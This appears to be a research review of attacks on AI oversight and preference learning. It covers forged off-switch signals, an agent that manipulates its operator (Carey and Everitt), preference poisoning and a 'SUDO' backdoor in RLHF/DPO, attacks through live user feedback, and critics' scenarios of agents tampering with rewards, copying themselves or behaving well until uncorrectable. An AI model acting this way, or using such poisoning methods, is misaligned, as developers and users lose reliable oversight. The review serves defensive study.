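
Forged approvals never make deferring worse than acting, since at worst the robot does what it would have done anyway, but they take away the benefit of having an overseer. Forged stops, by contrast, give the robot a reason to ignore its overseer.

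An agent that learns its overseer may be impersonated has less reason to defer, and further learning makes this worse. Suppose the agent believes with probability $p \geq 0.5$ that its action is good, and $q$ is the probability that the overseer's message is reversed. Acting is then worth $2p - 1$ and deferring is worth $p - q$, so deferring is better only if $q < 1 - p$. At 80% confidence the agent tolerates up to one reversed message in five, but at 99% it tolerates only one in a hundred. An attacker could exploit this by first feeding the agent demonstrations that make it confident of the wrong thing, then sending a few clumsy forgeries for it to detect. The agent would then take a real correction from its overseer for another forgery.

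This conclusion is weaker when the stakes are high. If the bad outcome is worth −10 instead of −1, acting at once is worth −1.2, so a robot that no longer trusts its overseer does better to switch itself off. Deferring is then worth $0.8 - 2.8q$, which is better than switching off until $q$ reaches about 0.29. Beyond that point, a robot that has the stakes right shuts down and becomes useless, but it does not act without oversight.

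The robot also has to know $q$, which it may not be able to infer from its own records. Suppose it has proposed many actions and received approval for 68% of them. Perhaps 68% were good and no answers were reversed. Or perhaps 80% were good and an attacker reversed a fifth of the answers, which also gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In the first case, deferring is worth 0.68 and acting is worth 0.36. In the second, both are worth 0.6. This is the same symmetry as in the No Free Lunch theorem, with approvals in place of rewards.

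### What the human doesn't know

Deference can fail without any forgery or error. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which only the user knows. The code suits one version or the other, which only the assistant knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

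| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 7/4. Even though the user is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goals, the best policy runs code without asking half the time. Always deferring is safe if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. Garber and colleagues prove that when the human knows less than that, telling the human more can make the AI defer less.

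More recent models change the source of the AI's willingness to defer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, but its AI asks for oversight because of rewards it has learned and has no built-in uncertainty about human values. Someone who corrupted those rewards could presumably teach the AI not to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) accounts for the burden of asking. If the AI asks about good and bad proposals alike, its asking doesn't help the human tell them apart, so the human either spends effort on oversight that changes nothing or blocks good proposals along with the bad.

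### Agents that decode their operators

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits lets the human decide whether to switch it off. Most assistants instead choose how to respond to a request, which leaves them room to reinterpret it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives an example in which this goes wrong.

An operator wants one of three things, numbered 0, 1 and 2, with equal probability. The agent can manipulate the operator before hearing the request. The operator asks for what they want unless manipulated, in which case they ask for the next number up, with 2 wrapping round to 0. An agent that knows this can manipulate the operator, subtract one from the answer and deliver the right thing. This gives an expected utility above 2/3, while leaving the operator alone and obeying gives exactly 2/3, so the agent manipulates.

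Manipulation shifts a second operator's answers the other way. An agent that expects one operator and meets the other applies the wrong correction, and its expected utility is −2/3, which is worse than shutting down. Plain obedience yields 2/3 with both. (The paper's text describes the second operator as immune to manipulation, but the policy it gives for this case only fits an operator whose answers shift, as the caption to its diagram has it.)

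In this example the agent manipulates the operator. An outsider can cause the same problem by deceiving or pressuring the operator, and has the advantage of being able to choose the distortion after learning how the agent corrects for it.

Carey and Everitt prove that a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning agent shuts down whenever it should under four conditions: its observations reveal the human's values, it controls its own shutdown, the human never requests shutdown needlessly, and it knows what the human has seen. A forged shutdown request breaks the third condition, and a staged demonstration can break the first. They propose instead to constrain the agent directly to obey every shutdown request, ensure that the human requests shutdown when it is needed, and act so that a shutdown does no harm on average. Under the last constraint, a forged request does fairly little damage, because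 only the work the agent would have done is lost. None of the three constraints stops an attacker who intercepts the real request. They also concede that two of the constraints refer to the human's true utility function, and that a designer who had that function could program the agent to maximise it.

### Several people teaching one robot

The assumption of identical payoffs fails when an agent serves more than one person, even if nobody means any harm. Suppose two flatmates each set the thermostat for a day while a learning controller watches, and the controller then holds the average of the two temperatures. One likes 18 degrees and the other likes 22, so if both are honest, the controller settles on 20. The second flatmate can get 22 by setting the thermostat to 26. If the first expects this, they can bring the average back to 18 by setting it to 10.

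*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) presents a solver for roughly this kind of cheating. Two simulated people each give a robot one path through a 5-by-6 grid. The robot pools the paths, infers a single reward function from them and acts on it. The solver looks for a second path whose features, averaged with those of the first person's path, match what the second person wants the robot to do. It balances this match against the reward that the second person collects along the path.

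The grid had three features, and each path had 40 steps. The second person gave the features weights of 0.9, 1 and 0. An honest demonstration was this person's best choice when the other person had similar tastes, caring only about the first feature. When the other person had opposed tastes, caring only about the third, the solver found a misleading path that served the second person better than an honest one.

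Better inference alone won't fix this. Fickinger and colleagues apply Gibbard's 1973 theorem about voting, which also limits strategyproof learning from ratings. If people care little about the demonstrations compared with what the robot does afterwards, any deterministic method that never rewards strategic behaviour must either restrict the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide. A follow-up, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), shows that the best lie is also practical to compute for a widely used family of methods, because the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

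The follow-up also offers a reply. The flatmate who demonstrates 26 degrees has to spend a day in a 26-degree flat. If rewards are whole numbers no greater than $M$, and people give their own demonstration more than $M$ times the weight they give the robot's later behaviour, then honesty is always their best strategy. In the gridworld, the simulated liar became honest once this weight passed about 100. Smaller costs help as well: with three voters, three options and a plurality vote, the share of preferences that can make lying worthwhile falls from a third to a ninth if people give the two stages equal weight. (The earlier paper instead gives one ninth as the size of the reduction, so the direction of this result is firmer than the figure.)

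Their real-world case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was repeating racist remarks within 24 hours. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had been reading people's work accounts, where posting a racist message has consequences for its author.

The conditions are demanding, though. A theorem in the earlier paper gives the number of turns each person must take at the controls before the robot acts alone for a single turn. If the best option is worth 1 to someone and the next best 0.9, they need more than 100 turns before the theorem rules out strategies that are honest less than 90% of the time. Developers want the opposite ratio, a few demonstrations followed by years of use. Dishonest demonstrations also hurt the demonstrator only if they have to live with the results, which a prankster with a throwaway account or a burglar who wants the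 back door left open does not.

### Hostile teachers who fake nothing

A teacher can also do damage just by choosing which examples the learner sees. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* on several tasks, including inverse reinforcement learning on an 8 by 8 grid. Each square had a random reward between −2 and 2, which the learner had to infer. At every step the computer drew 20 random examples, each pairing a square with a move, and a simulated teacher picked one for the learner to study. The helpful teacher picked the example that would bring the learner closest to the true rewards, while the hostile one picked the least useful example. The hostile teacher faked no data, so the assumption it broke was that nobody steers which data the learner sees.

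An ordinary learner barely improved under the hostile teacher. A learner that knew the teacher was hostile improved steadily, because it also drew conclusions from the examples the teacher passed over. Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with image classification, regression and a task on simplifying equations, and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that a learner with a richer model of its teacher can recover much of the information a hostile teacher tries to withhold.

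The learner had to be told which kind of teacher it had. In a related study, 20 university students taught simplified 5 by 5 maps, and a learner that assumed its teacher was helpful did better than an ordinary learner. When a random picker replaced the students, the same assumption did not help and made the results more erratic, because the learner treated the random choices as informative. A hostile teacher who acted helpful at first would probably do more damage, though Yuan and colleagues did not test that.

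Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to another kind of richer model at the end of their off-switch paper, in which the robot's policy is robust to a whole class of human behaviour. In the spoofed-signal example, a designer who knows only that $q$ is at most 0.1 can still have the robot defer, because deferring is worth at least 0.7 and acting is worth 0.6. This replaces the assumption of an honest channel with an assumed limit on corruption, and somebody has to make sure that attackers stay within that limit.

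Authentication is a direct way to do that. If cryptographic signatures on the overseer's messages cut $q$ from 0.3 to 0.02, the value of deferring rises from 0.5 to 0.78, and the robot has a reason to defer again. But a signature shows only who sent a decision. A shop manager who approves a refund because of a doctored photograph sends an authentic message that is still wrong, and it counts towards $q$ just as a forgery does. Even with a low $q$, a very confident robot that simply maximises expected value would still bypass its overseer. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 0.98 and deferring over the authenticated channel is worth 0.97.

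## Learning from raters who may lie or have their own aims

Much of what a language model learns about human preferences comes from people its developer has never met, often raters recruited through outsourcing firms and crowdwork sites. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) that an attacker could sign up as a rater, bribe existing raters, or infect their computers with malware that submits false answers. They add that nobody can reliably find the false answers by reading through all of them, because a strange preference may be sincere.

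### From paired answers to behaviour

Developers usually turn such judgements into behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides into four stages. First, developers fine-tune a model on example conversations so that it replies in the right format. Second, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Third, developers train a reward model on many such choices. Fourth, they use reinforcement learning, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to adjust the language model so that it produces answers the reward model scores highly.

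To get from choices to scores, the developers need a premise about raters. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

$$P(y \succ z \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $z$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, a rater picks each answer with probability one half. If they differ by 1, the rater picks the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. The developers look for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

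In the last stage they maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau},$$

where a larger $\tau$ means a stronger penalty. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), substitutes this formula into the Bradley–Terry fit and trains the language model on the choices directly, without a separate reward model.

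According to Wu and colleagues, the preference model assumes that a person has a true but unknown utility function and reports it with random noise. Fitting the model therefore treats disagreement between raters as noise around shared values. A bribed rater's votes are consistent with the model and only make the gap between two answers look smaller than it is. The same votes can therefore come from honest raters comparing answers of similar quality or from a group that includes liars when one answer is clearly better.

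### How few votes it takes

Suppose 100 honest raters compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. The fitted reward gap is $\ln(70/30) \approx 0.85$ in A's favour. If 40 attackers join and all vote for B, the answers tie at 70 votes each, and one more attacker gives B the majority. In general, if attackers cast a share $f$ of the votes on this comparison, A's share is $0.7(1 - f)$, which falls below one half once $f$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

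Losing the majority matters because the last stage of training amplifies the majority's preference. Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, the value Kusaka and colleagues use in their DPO experiments, and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. Trained only on honest votes, the model gives A rather than B 99.98% of the time. If attackers supply 40% of the votes, A's share of the votes falls to 42%, the reward gap becomes −0.32, and the trained model gives A about 4% of the time.

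If questions like this make up 0.5% of the data, attackers can flip all of them with 0.5% × 29%, or about 0.14%, of all votes (some 1,430 in a million). Spread evenly over the whole data set, the same votes would have almost no effect, lowering A's typical share from 70% to 69.9%. An auditor who reports that 99.86% of the votes are honest has therefore said little about how the model will behave on the topic the attackers chose.

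The example treats each question separately, while a real reward model generalises from one question to others. Only experiments can show whether honest votes on similar questions would pull the score of A back up, or whether the false votes would distort the scores on questions the attackers never saw.

### Attacks on collected preference data

The early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used open models that are small by current standards. In *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Wang, Wu and colleagues studied an attacker with little access, a rater who can swap which of two given answers ranks higher but can't write prompts or answers. The attacker's goal was to make the model give longer answers, which cost users and providers more because they pay by the token. The method starts with pairs in which the raters preferred the shorter answer. It keeps those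 whose two answers get nearly equal scores from an unpoisoned reward model, so that a swap does little damage to safety training, and then swaps the pairs with the largest difference in length. This requires the whole data set and the unpoisoned reward model, which an ordinary rater wouldn't have.

| Training labels | Average length in tokens | Longer than the clean model's answer | Harmful answers |
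|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| Swapped at random | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| Swapped by the method | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| Same, without the safety filter | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, so a developer who tested just the reward model would probably miss the attack. The rise in harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9% might still reveal the attack. Wang and colleagues also tried to confine the effect to questions beginning with "How". Answers to 70% of those questions grew longer, but so did answers to 54% of other questions.

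Rando and Tramèr study an attacker with a harder goal, which is to plant a backdoor, a secret word that makes the model comply with any harmful request. The attacker writes harmful prompts, adds "SUDO" at the end, and labels the more harmful answer as the better one. They simulated the attack on a public Anthropic data set, with LLaMA-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the smaller reward model. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 43% when the word was present and stayed at about 74% when it was absent.

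The language model proved much harder to corrupt. The backdoor survived PPO only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, or 3% if the developers trained for two passes instead of one or the attacker targeted only one topic, murder. Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack. During PPO, the attacker neither writes nor labels the answers, so the attack acts only through the corrupted reward model, which can reward a harmful answer only if the language model happens to produce one. Even the 5% figure assumes that the developers reuse the attacker's prompts in that stage and don't check the labels.

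DPO omits the stage that gave this protection. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and others found in 2024 that poisoning 0.5% of the preferences could plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. The two experiments differ in other ways, so the tenfold gap is only suggestive.

Wu and colleagues tested attacks with the easiest goal, raising or lowering the reward of chosen outcomes. Their attacker can flip a limited number of labels and has either full or partial knowledge of the data set and the model's architecture. One attack computes which flips would help most, and a simpler one flips the labels on comparisons whose answers most resemble the target. In safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model, flipping 0.3% of the labels succeeded nearly every time, and several existing defences made almost no difference. In other domains, such as simulated robot control and product recommendations,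 the best attacks often had to flip labels on 1–10% of the data.

The often-quoted figure of 0.3% is consistent with Rando and Tramèr's 5%, because changing a reward model's scores for a few chosen answers takes a much smaller share of poisoned data than changing what the finished model does on every prompt.

### What an attacker has to pay

Work since 2025 has replaced single demonstrations with calculations of the cheapest possible attack. Kusaka and colleagues start from a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features. Fitting it by Bradley–Terry uses the labels only through certain totals, one for each feature, so different sets of false labels can produce exactly the same reward model. If $\theta_O$ lists the honest choice probabilities, $\theta_A$ those under some existing attack, and $\zeta$ the changes of a cheaper one, the two attacks are equivalent when

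$$\Phi \zeta = \Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O),$$

where each column of $\Phi$ holds the differences in features between two answers. Suppose length is the only feature. Ten flips on pairs whose answers differ by 10 words then have the same effect as one flip on a pair that differs by 100 words.

Kusaka and colleagues used this to reduce the number of flips in the attack of Wang and colleagues, which was limited to 5% of the labels. They cut the flips by 8–13% on a data set of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20–30% on one of about 161,000. This sometimes weakened the attack. In the case with the largest cut, the poisoned model's answers were on average 27% longer than the clean model's, compared with 55% under the original attack. On a data set of 3,820 comparisons they couldn't reduce the flips, because the models had more features than there were training examples. When features are fixed, richer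 ones generally force the attacker to flip more labels, since there are more totals to match. If training can also change the features, the theoretical minimum may be much lower, though Kusaka and colleagues consider that worst case unrealistic.

A similar property holds for a simple form of DPO in which the policy is a weighted combination of fixed features. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show that flipping a comparison shifts the training gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) by a fixed vector. Training settles where the gradient is zero. An attacker who wants it to settle on a particular policy must therefore find flips whose vectors cancel the honest gradient $g^{\dagger}$ at that policy:

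$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} v_i = -g^{\dagger}.$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of flipped comparisons and $v_i$ is the shift from flipping comparison $i$. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues built two shortcuts and tested them on real preference data. One recovered a set of 7 flips among 50 comparisons, and the other was also tested on 10 flips among 401. In the smaller test, the poisoned policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's target. The experimenters planted these solutions by choosing the flips first and deriving the target from them, so the tests show that an attacker can find an attack that needs few flips when one exists, but not that such an attack exists for every target.

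The same geometry gives guarantees against attack. No vector $v_i$ is longer than $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a training setting, so an exact attack needs at least $\lVert g^{\dagger} \rVert / (2\beta)$ flips. If the honest gradient at the target has length 40 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. Further tests account for how closely the vectors align. A developer could use them to identify harmful policies that an attacker cannot produce with a given number of flips, at least for policies of this simple form.

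Attackers can also add new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and others, which shows that misleading offline RLHF this way takes a number of poisoned comparisons proportional to the size of the original data set. A fixed number of false comparisons would therefore have less effect as a company collects more data. But the vote example suggests that this protection is limited, because if the new data is about other topics, the attackers' share of the comparisons on their chosen topic stays the same.

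### When the learner chooses the questions

All these attacks target a finished data set, but a continually learning agent keeps asking for judgements, and what it has learnt so far affects what it asks next. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues analyse an attacker who sits between the learner and its raters. Every rater is honest, and the attack instead violates the clean-channel assumption.

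The learner tries a behaviour, asks people several times whether they prefer it to a fixed reference behaviour, and estimates its reward from the average reply. It stops asking once every reward function it still considers possible gives nearly the same estimate. The attacker has a target policy, and passes on the real replies when the learner tries a behaviour that fits it. Otherwise, the attacker replaces them with random replies drawn as though the behaviour had zero reward.

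The target is the best policy under these replies, and Yang and colleagues prove that with high probability the learner ends up with a policy that scores nearly as well on the false rewards. The attack needs few false replies because an efficient learner soon stops trying behaviours that seem worthless, and the attacker doesn't have to falsify replies to questions the learner no longer asks. An attacker who starts early can therefore stop honest raters from ever seeing the better alternative. The attack requires control of the connection, whereas a thumbs-up button on a live product gives anyone with an account a weaker kind of access.

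The proposed defence adds a bonus to the learner's reward estimates, so the learner keeps trying options that the evidence seems to have ruled out. The size of the bonus depends on how many replies the attacker could falsify. If the size is right, the learner can find the best policy despite the attack, and it behaves like the standard method when there is no attack. However, someone has to supply an upper limit on the number of falsified replies, and the raters have to answer more questions.

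### Discarding the most powerful comparisons

Most earlier work on making RLHF and DPO robust assumed random errors, which seldom overturn a majority as targeted votes do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, turned their analysis of the attack into a defence. A flip shifts the gradient by a vector whose length depends only on the two answers and not on the label. A developer can therefore compute, before training, how much damage a false label on each comparison could do. The method, Trim-K, assumes at most $K$ flips among $N$ comparisons and deletes the $K$ comparisons with the greatest potential for damage, honest or not. If $\delta(K)$ is the greatest potential among those that remain, the surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most

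$$\frac{K\,\delta(K)}{N - K}.$$

A softer version keeps the dangerous comparisons but gives them less weight. Both versions have a drawback even when nobody attacks, because comparisons between very different answers also tend to be informative.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set with 30% of the labels flipped, a rate they call a severe stress test. They measured how far the trained policy diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the greatest potential for damage, the divergence was 0.155 with ordinary DPO, 0.064 with soft trimming and 0.018 with Trim-K. This is the most favourable case for the defence, because the attacker chose the same comparisons that Trim-K deletes. Trimming helped much less against an attack aimed at a particular policy, where adding it to a penalty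 that keeps the policy close to its starting point reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118.

The developer must also know $K$. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards good data. On three data sets, trimming combined with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when attackers had flipped 20–30% of the labels, but with smaller budgets the defence could do more harm than the attack. Since the attacks described above succeeded with budgets between 0.3% and 5%, the defence has so far worked mainly against attackers with far larger budgets than they need.

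### Raters who exaggerate

Few raters want to sabotage a model, but many might like it to share their views. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study $k$ labellers who each have their own reward function and want the final policy to do well by it. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others report:

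$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat{\pi}(\mathcal{D}_i^{*}, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat{\pi}(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i, \mathcal{D}_{-i}))\big].$$

$J_i$ is the value of a policy to labeller $i$, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy that the method produces. $\mathcal{D}_i^{*}$ is the labeller's truthful choices, $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_i$ is any choices they misreport, and $\mathcal{D}_{-i}$ is the other labellers' choices.

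An example from the paper shows how a method can fail this test. An engineer cares only about the accuracy of answers, and a receptionist only about their warmth. Answer $a$ scores 1/2 on both, while answer $b$ scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both people report honestly, $a$ is worth 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and $b$ is worth 3/4, so a system that maximises the total gives $a$. But if the engineer votes against warm answers, pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like accuracy, their reported reward for $a$ is 1/2 - 1/2 = 0. The total for $a$ falls to 1/2, so the system gives $b$. The engineer's real benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the receptionist's falls from 1/2 to 0.

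The loss can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined an existing method that estimates a reward function for each labeller and adds them up. In their example, all but one of the labellers mildly favour the same answer. The remaining labeller falsely claims to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody, and this outweighs everyone else's preferences combined. The learned policy loses almost all the value of the best policy, and the liar gains very little.

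Raters can exaggerate how strongly they feel without ever stating it, because the Bradley–Terry model treats consistency as strength of feeling. Somebody who picks the warmer answer 60% of the time appears to care a little, and somebody who always picks it appears to care a lot. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) confirms that this is what makes exaggeration possible. If raters choose without any randomness, they can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly, and RLHF converges to a strategyproof voting rule. When their choices are partly random, RLHF still stays close to that rule if they have clear preferences on every question the deployed model will face. Raters should therefore gain most from exaggerating on questions where their preferences are weak.

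### What honesty costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method with $k$ labellers can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable total value to them. The proof recasts RLHF as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. As with a robot that has several human teachers, the theorem leaves only rules that let one person decide, rules that allow only two possible outcomes, and random mixes of such rules. Suppose the system follows one labeller out of ten, who values answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.99. The other nine value A at almost nothing and B at 1. The system gives A, for a total value of about 1, although B would bring nearly 10.

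Several research groups have proposed getting round the theorem by paying raters in a way that rewards honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. They instead assume that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently, for example making answers warmer without making them less accurate. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, with a margin of error. These maximum likelihood estimates (MLEs) come from fitting the usual Bradley–Terry model to each rater's choices. The method then takes the median weight for each feature across raters and selects the policy with the best worst-case result across the medians those margins allow.

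To see why a median helps, add a teacher who gives accuracy and warmth a weight of 1/2 each. The honest weights on warmth are 0 for the engineer, 1 for the receptionist and 1/2 for the teacher, and both the average and the median are 1/2. If the engineer reports −1, the average drops to 1/6, which is enough to make the system switch to answer $b$. The median stays at 1/2, so the system still gives $a$ and the lie gains nothing. (With only two answers to choose from, the system can't adjust accuracy and warmth independently, so this illustrates the mechanism but isn't a case that the guarantee covers.)

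If the system could observe the weights directly, honesty would always be a best strategy. It sees only noisy choices, and an estimation error can change the sign of a weight near zero, so a small incentive to lie remains. That incentive shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller, provided that each labeller's comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. Leaving aside such coverage factors, the policy falls short of the best one by an amount of order

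$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}.$$

More labellers reduce the first term but increase the second. Going from 10 labellers to 100 cuts the first term to about a third, but each labeller must then make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing.

The results also assume that the labellers are representative of the people the system should serve, and that each decides alone whether to lie. A person who controls more than half of the accounts can set every median.

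## Learning from the feedback of live users

A company that hires raters can decide whom to hire and what to ask them. When it trains a system on feedback from its users instead, anyone with an account can teach the system, on any topic and as often as they like. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an influential case for continual learning, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience of the world, and that user feedback can keep their goals on course by correcting their rewards along the way.

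### A reward that users adjust

Silver and Sutton object that paid raters judge an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert reading a cake recipe has to guess how the cake will taste, while a user who has baked it can report how it tasted. They call signals that come from such consequences grounded, and their examples include heart rate, exam results, profit, carbon dioxide levels and likes. No single signal would suit a general assistant, so they suggest using a neural network as the reward function. It would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output one number. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

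Users also report how satisfied they are, and these reports adjust the network. The paper describes the two levels in words, which amount to

$$\max_{\phi} \; F(\pi_\phi), \qquad \pi_\phi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_\phi(o_t)\Big].$$

At the lower level, the agent looks for the policy $\pi_\phi$ that collects the most reward $r_\phi$ from its observations $o_t$. The upper level adjusts the settings $\phi$ of the reward network to improve the users' feedback $F$. In the furniture shop, the lower level might reward the assistant for low refund costs and repeat orders. If shoppers became annoyed, the upper level would shift weight from low refund costs to repeat orders.

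Silver and Sutton count this as a safety benefit. They argue that an agent told to make paperclips would not use up the Earth's resources, because signs of human concern would change its reward first. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They concede that this approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

But $F$ is only what people report. The upper level can correct the lower one only if users report honestly and what they approve of is good for them. Silver and Sutton do not discuss users who misreport their satisfaction.

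Critics in alignment research object that the scheme fails even with ideal users. A capable agent that maximises some mix of heart rate, sleep and steps has an incentive to force the user to exercise, or to tamper with the step counter. The upper level only chooses the mix, so it can't prevent this if every mix rewards something harmful when pursued hard enough. Penalising signs of distress would also give the agent an incentive to suppress those signs.

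Their other objection is that feedback can come too late. An agent that plans ahead acts on its learned estimate of what will bring reward, and feedback corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted. By then, it may have copied itself to another computer or rewritten its reward function. A good enough planner would also foresee the correction and behave well until nobody could correct it. Rewarding only short-term results would weaken the motive for such plans, but it would also give up the planning over months and years that Silver and Sutton want.

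The first objection holds only if every available mix is dangerous, which the critics support with examples but don't prove. They also accept that today's language models are different, since most of their behaviour comes from human text. An optimist might reply that developers have to stop agents from cheating before anyone will pay for them, which seems right for cheating that customers notice.

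### What developers disclose about live training

*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues that a developer who largely ignores the reward signal available after release gives up performance indefinitely. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains a personal agent on whatever follows its actions, including a repeated question, a correction or an explicit rating, so that the agent improves through use. The agents run on users' own devices and connect to the training server with confidential keys. A key can identify the account that sent the feedback, but it can't verify that the feedback is true.

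Cursor has published the most detail about a live product. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe the training of its code-completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In their simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion is worth

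$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model learns to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance. A full cycle takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The same arithmetic gives the share of dishonest users needed to mislead the model. Suppose honest programmers accept a certain insecure suggestion 10% of the time, so the model learns to withhold it. If a share $f$ of the people who see it accept it every time, the acceptance rate becomes $0.1 + 0.9f$, which passes 25% once $f$ exceeds one in six. That would take many accounts for a popular programming library, but only seven for an obscure one with thirty honest users.

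Neither of Cursor's accounts describes any check on whether users are honest. The Composer team runs regression tests and monitors quantities such as how often the model edits code. These checks would probably catch a general decline in the model, but could easily miss a decline on a single obscure library. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the additional training data for the later Composer 2.5 as undisclosed. Cursor may well filter feedback without publishing how.

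Live feedback is noisy, so Jackson and colleagues currently use large batches, which also dilute any one person's influence. Two of their plans would give each user more influence. They expect agents to work on longer tasks, for which feedback will be rarer but clearer, and they are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If a model learned only from a single company's staff, far fewer people's feedback would dilute a saboteur's, though the company would at least know who its users were.

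### What one dishonest user can change

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested three reasons developers have had to think that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are safe to learn from, using an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The reasons are that one person's ratings should have little effect among everyone else's, that this kind of training is supposed to change a model's tone more than its knowledge, and that users can rate only what the model has already written.

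Their training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs no pairs of answers. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a rating $f$ of +1 or −1, it minimises

$$1 - \sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r(x,y) - z(x)\,]\big).$$

Here $r$ is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began, $z$ measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall, and $\beta$ is a training setting. A thumbs-up therefore pushes the model towards the answer it has just given. The attacker uses prompts that sometimes make the model produce a false statement, and upvotes the statement when it appears. The attacker hopes the model's preference for the statement will carry over to ordinary questions from other people.

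It did. Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of the attacker's ratings and ordinary ones. They then asked questions with two possible answers, and counted how often the model gave the attacker's answer the higher probability:

| What the attacker planted | Attacker's ratings | Ordinary ratings | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
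| Facts about invented things, such as an animal called a wag | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompt |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Code that skips a security check | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

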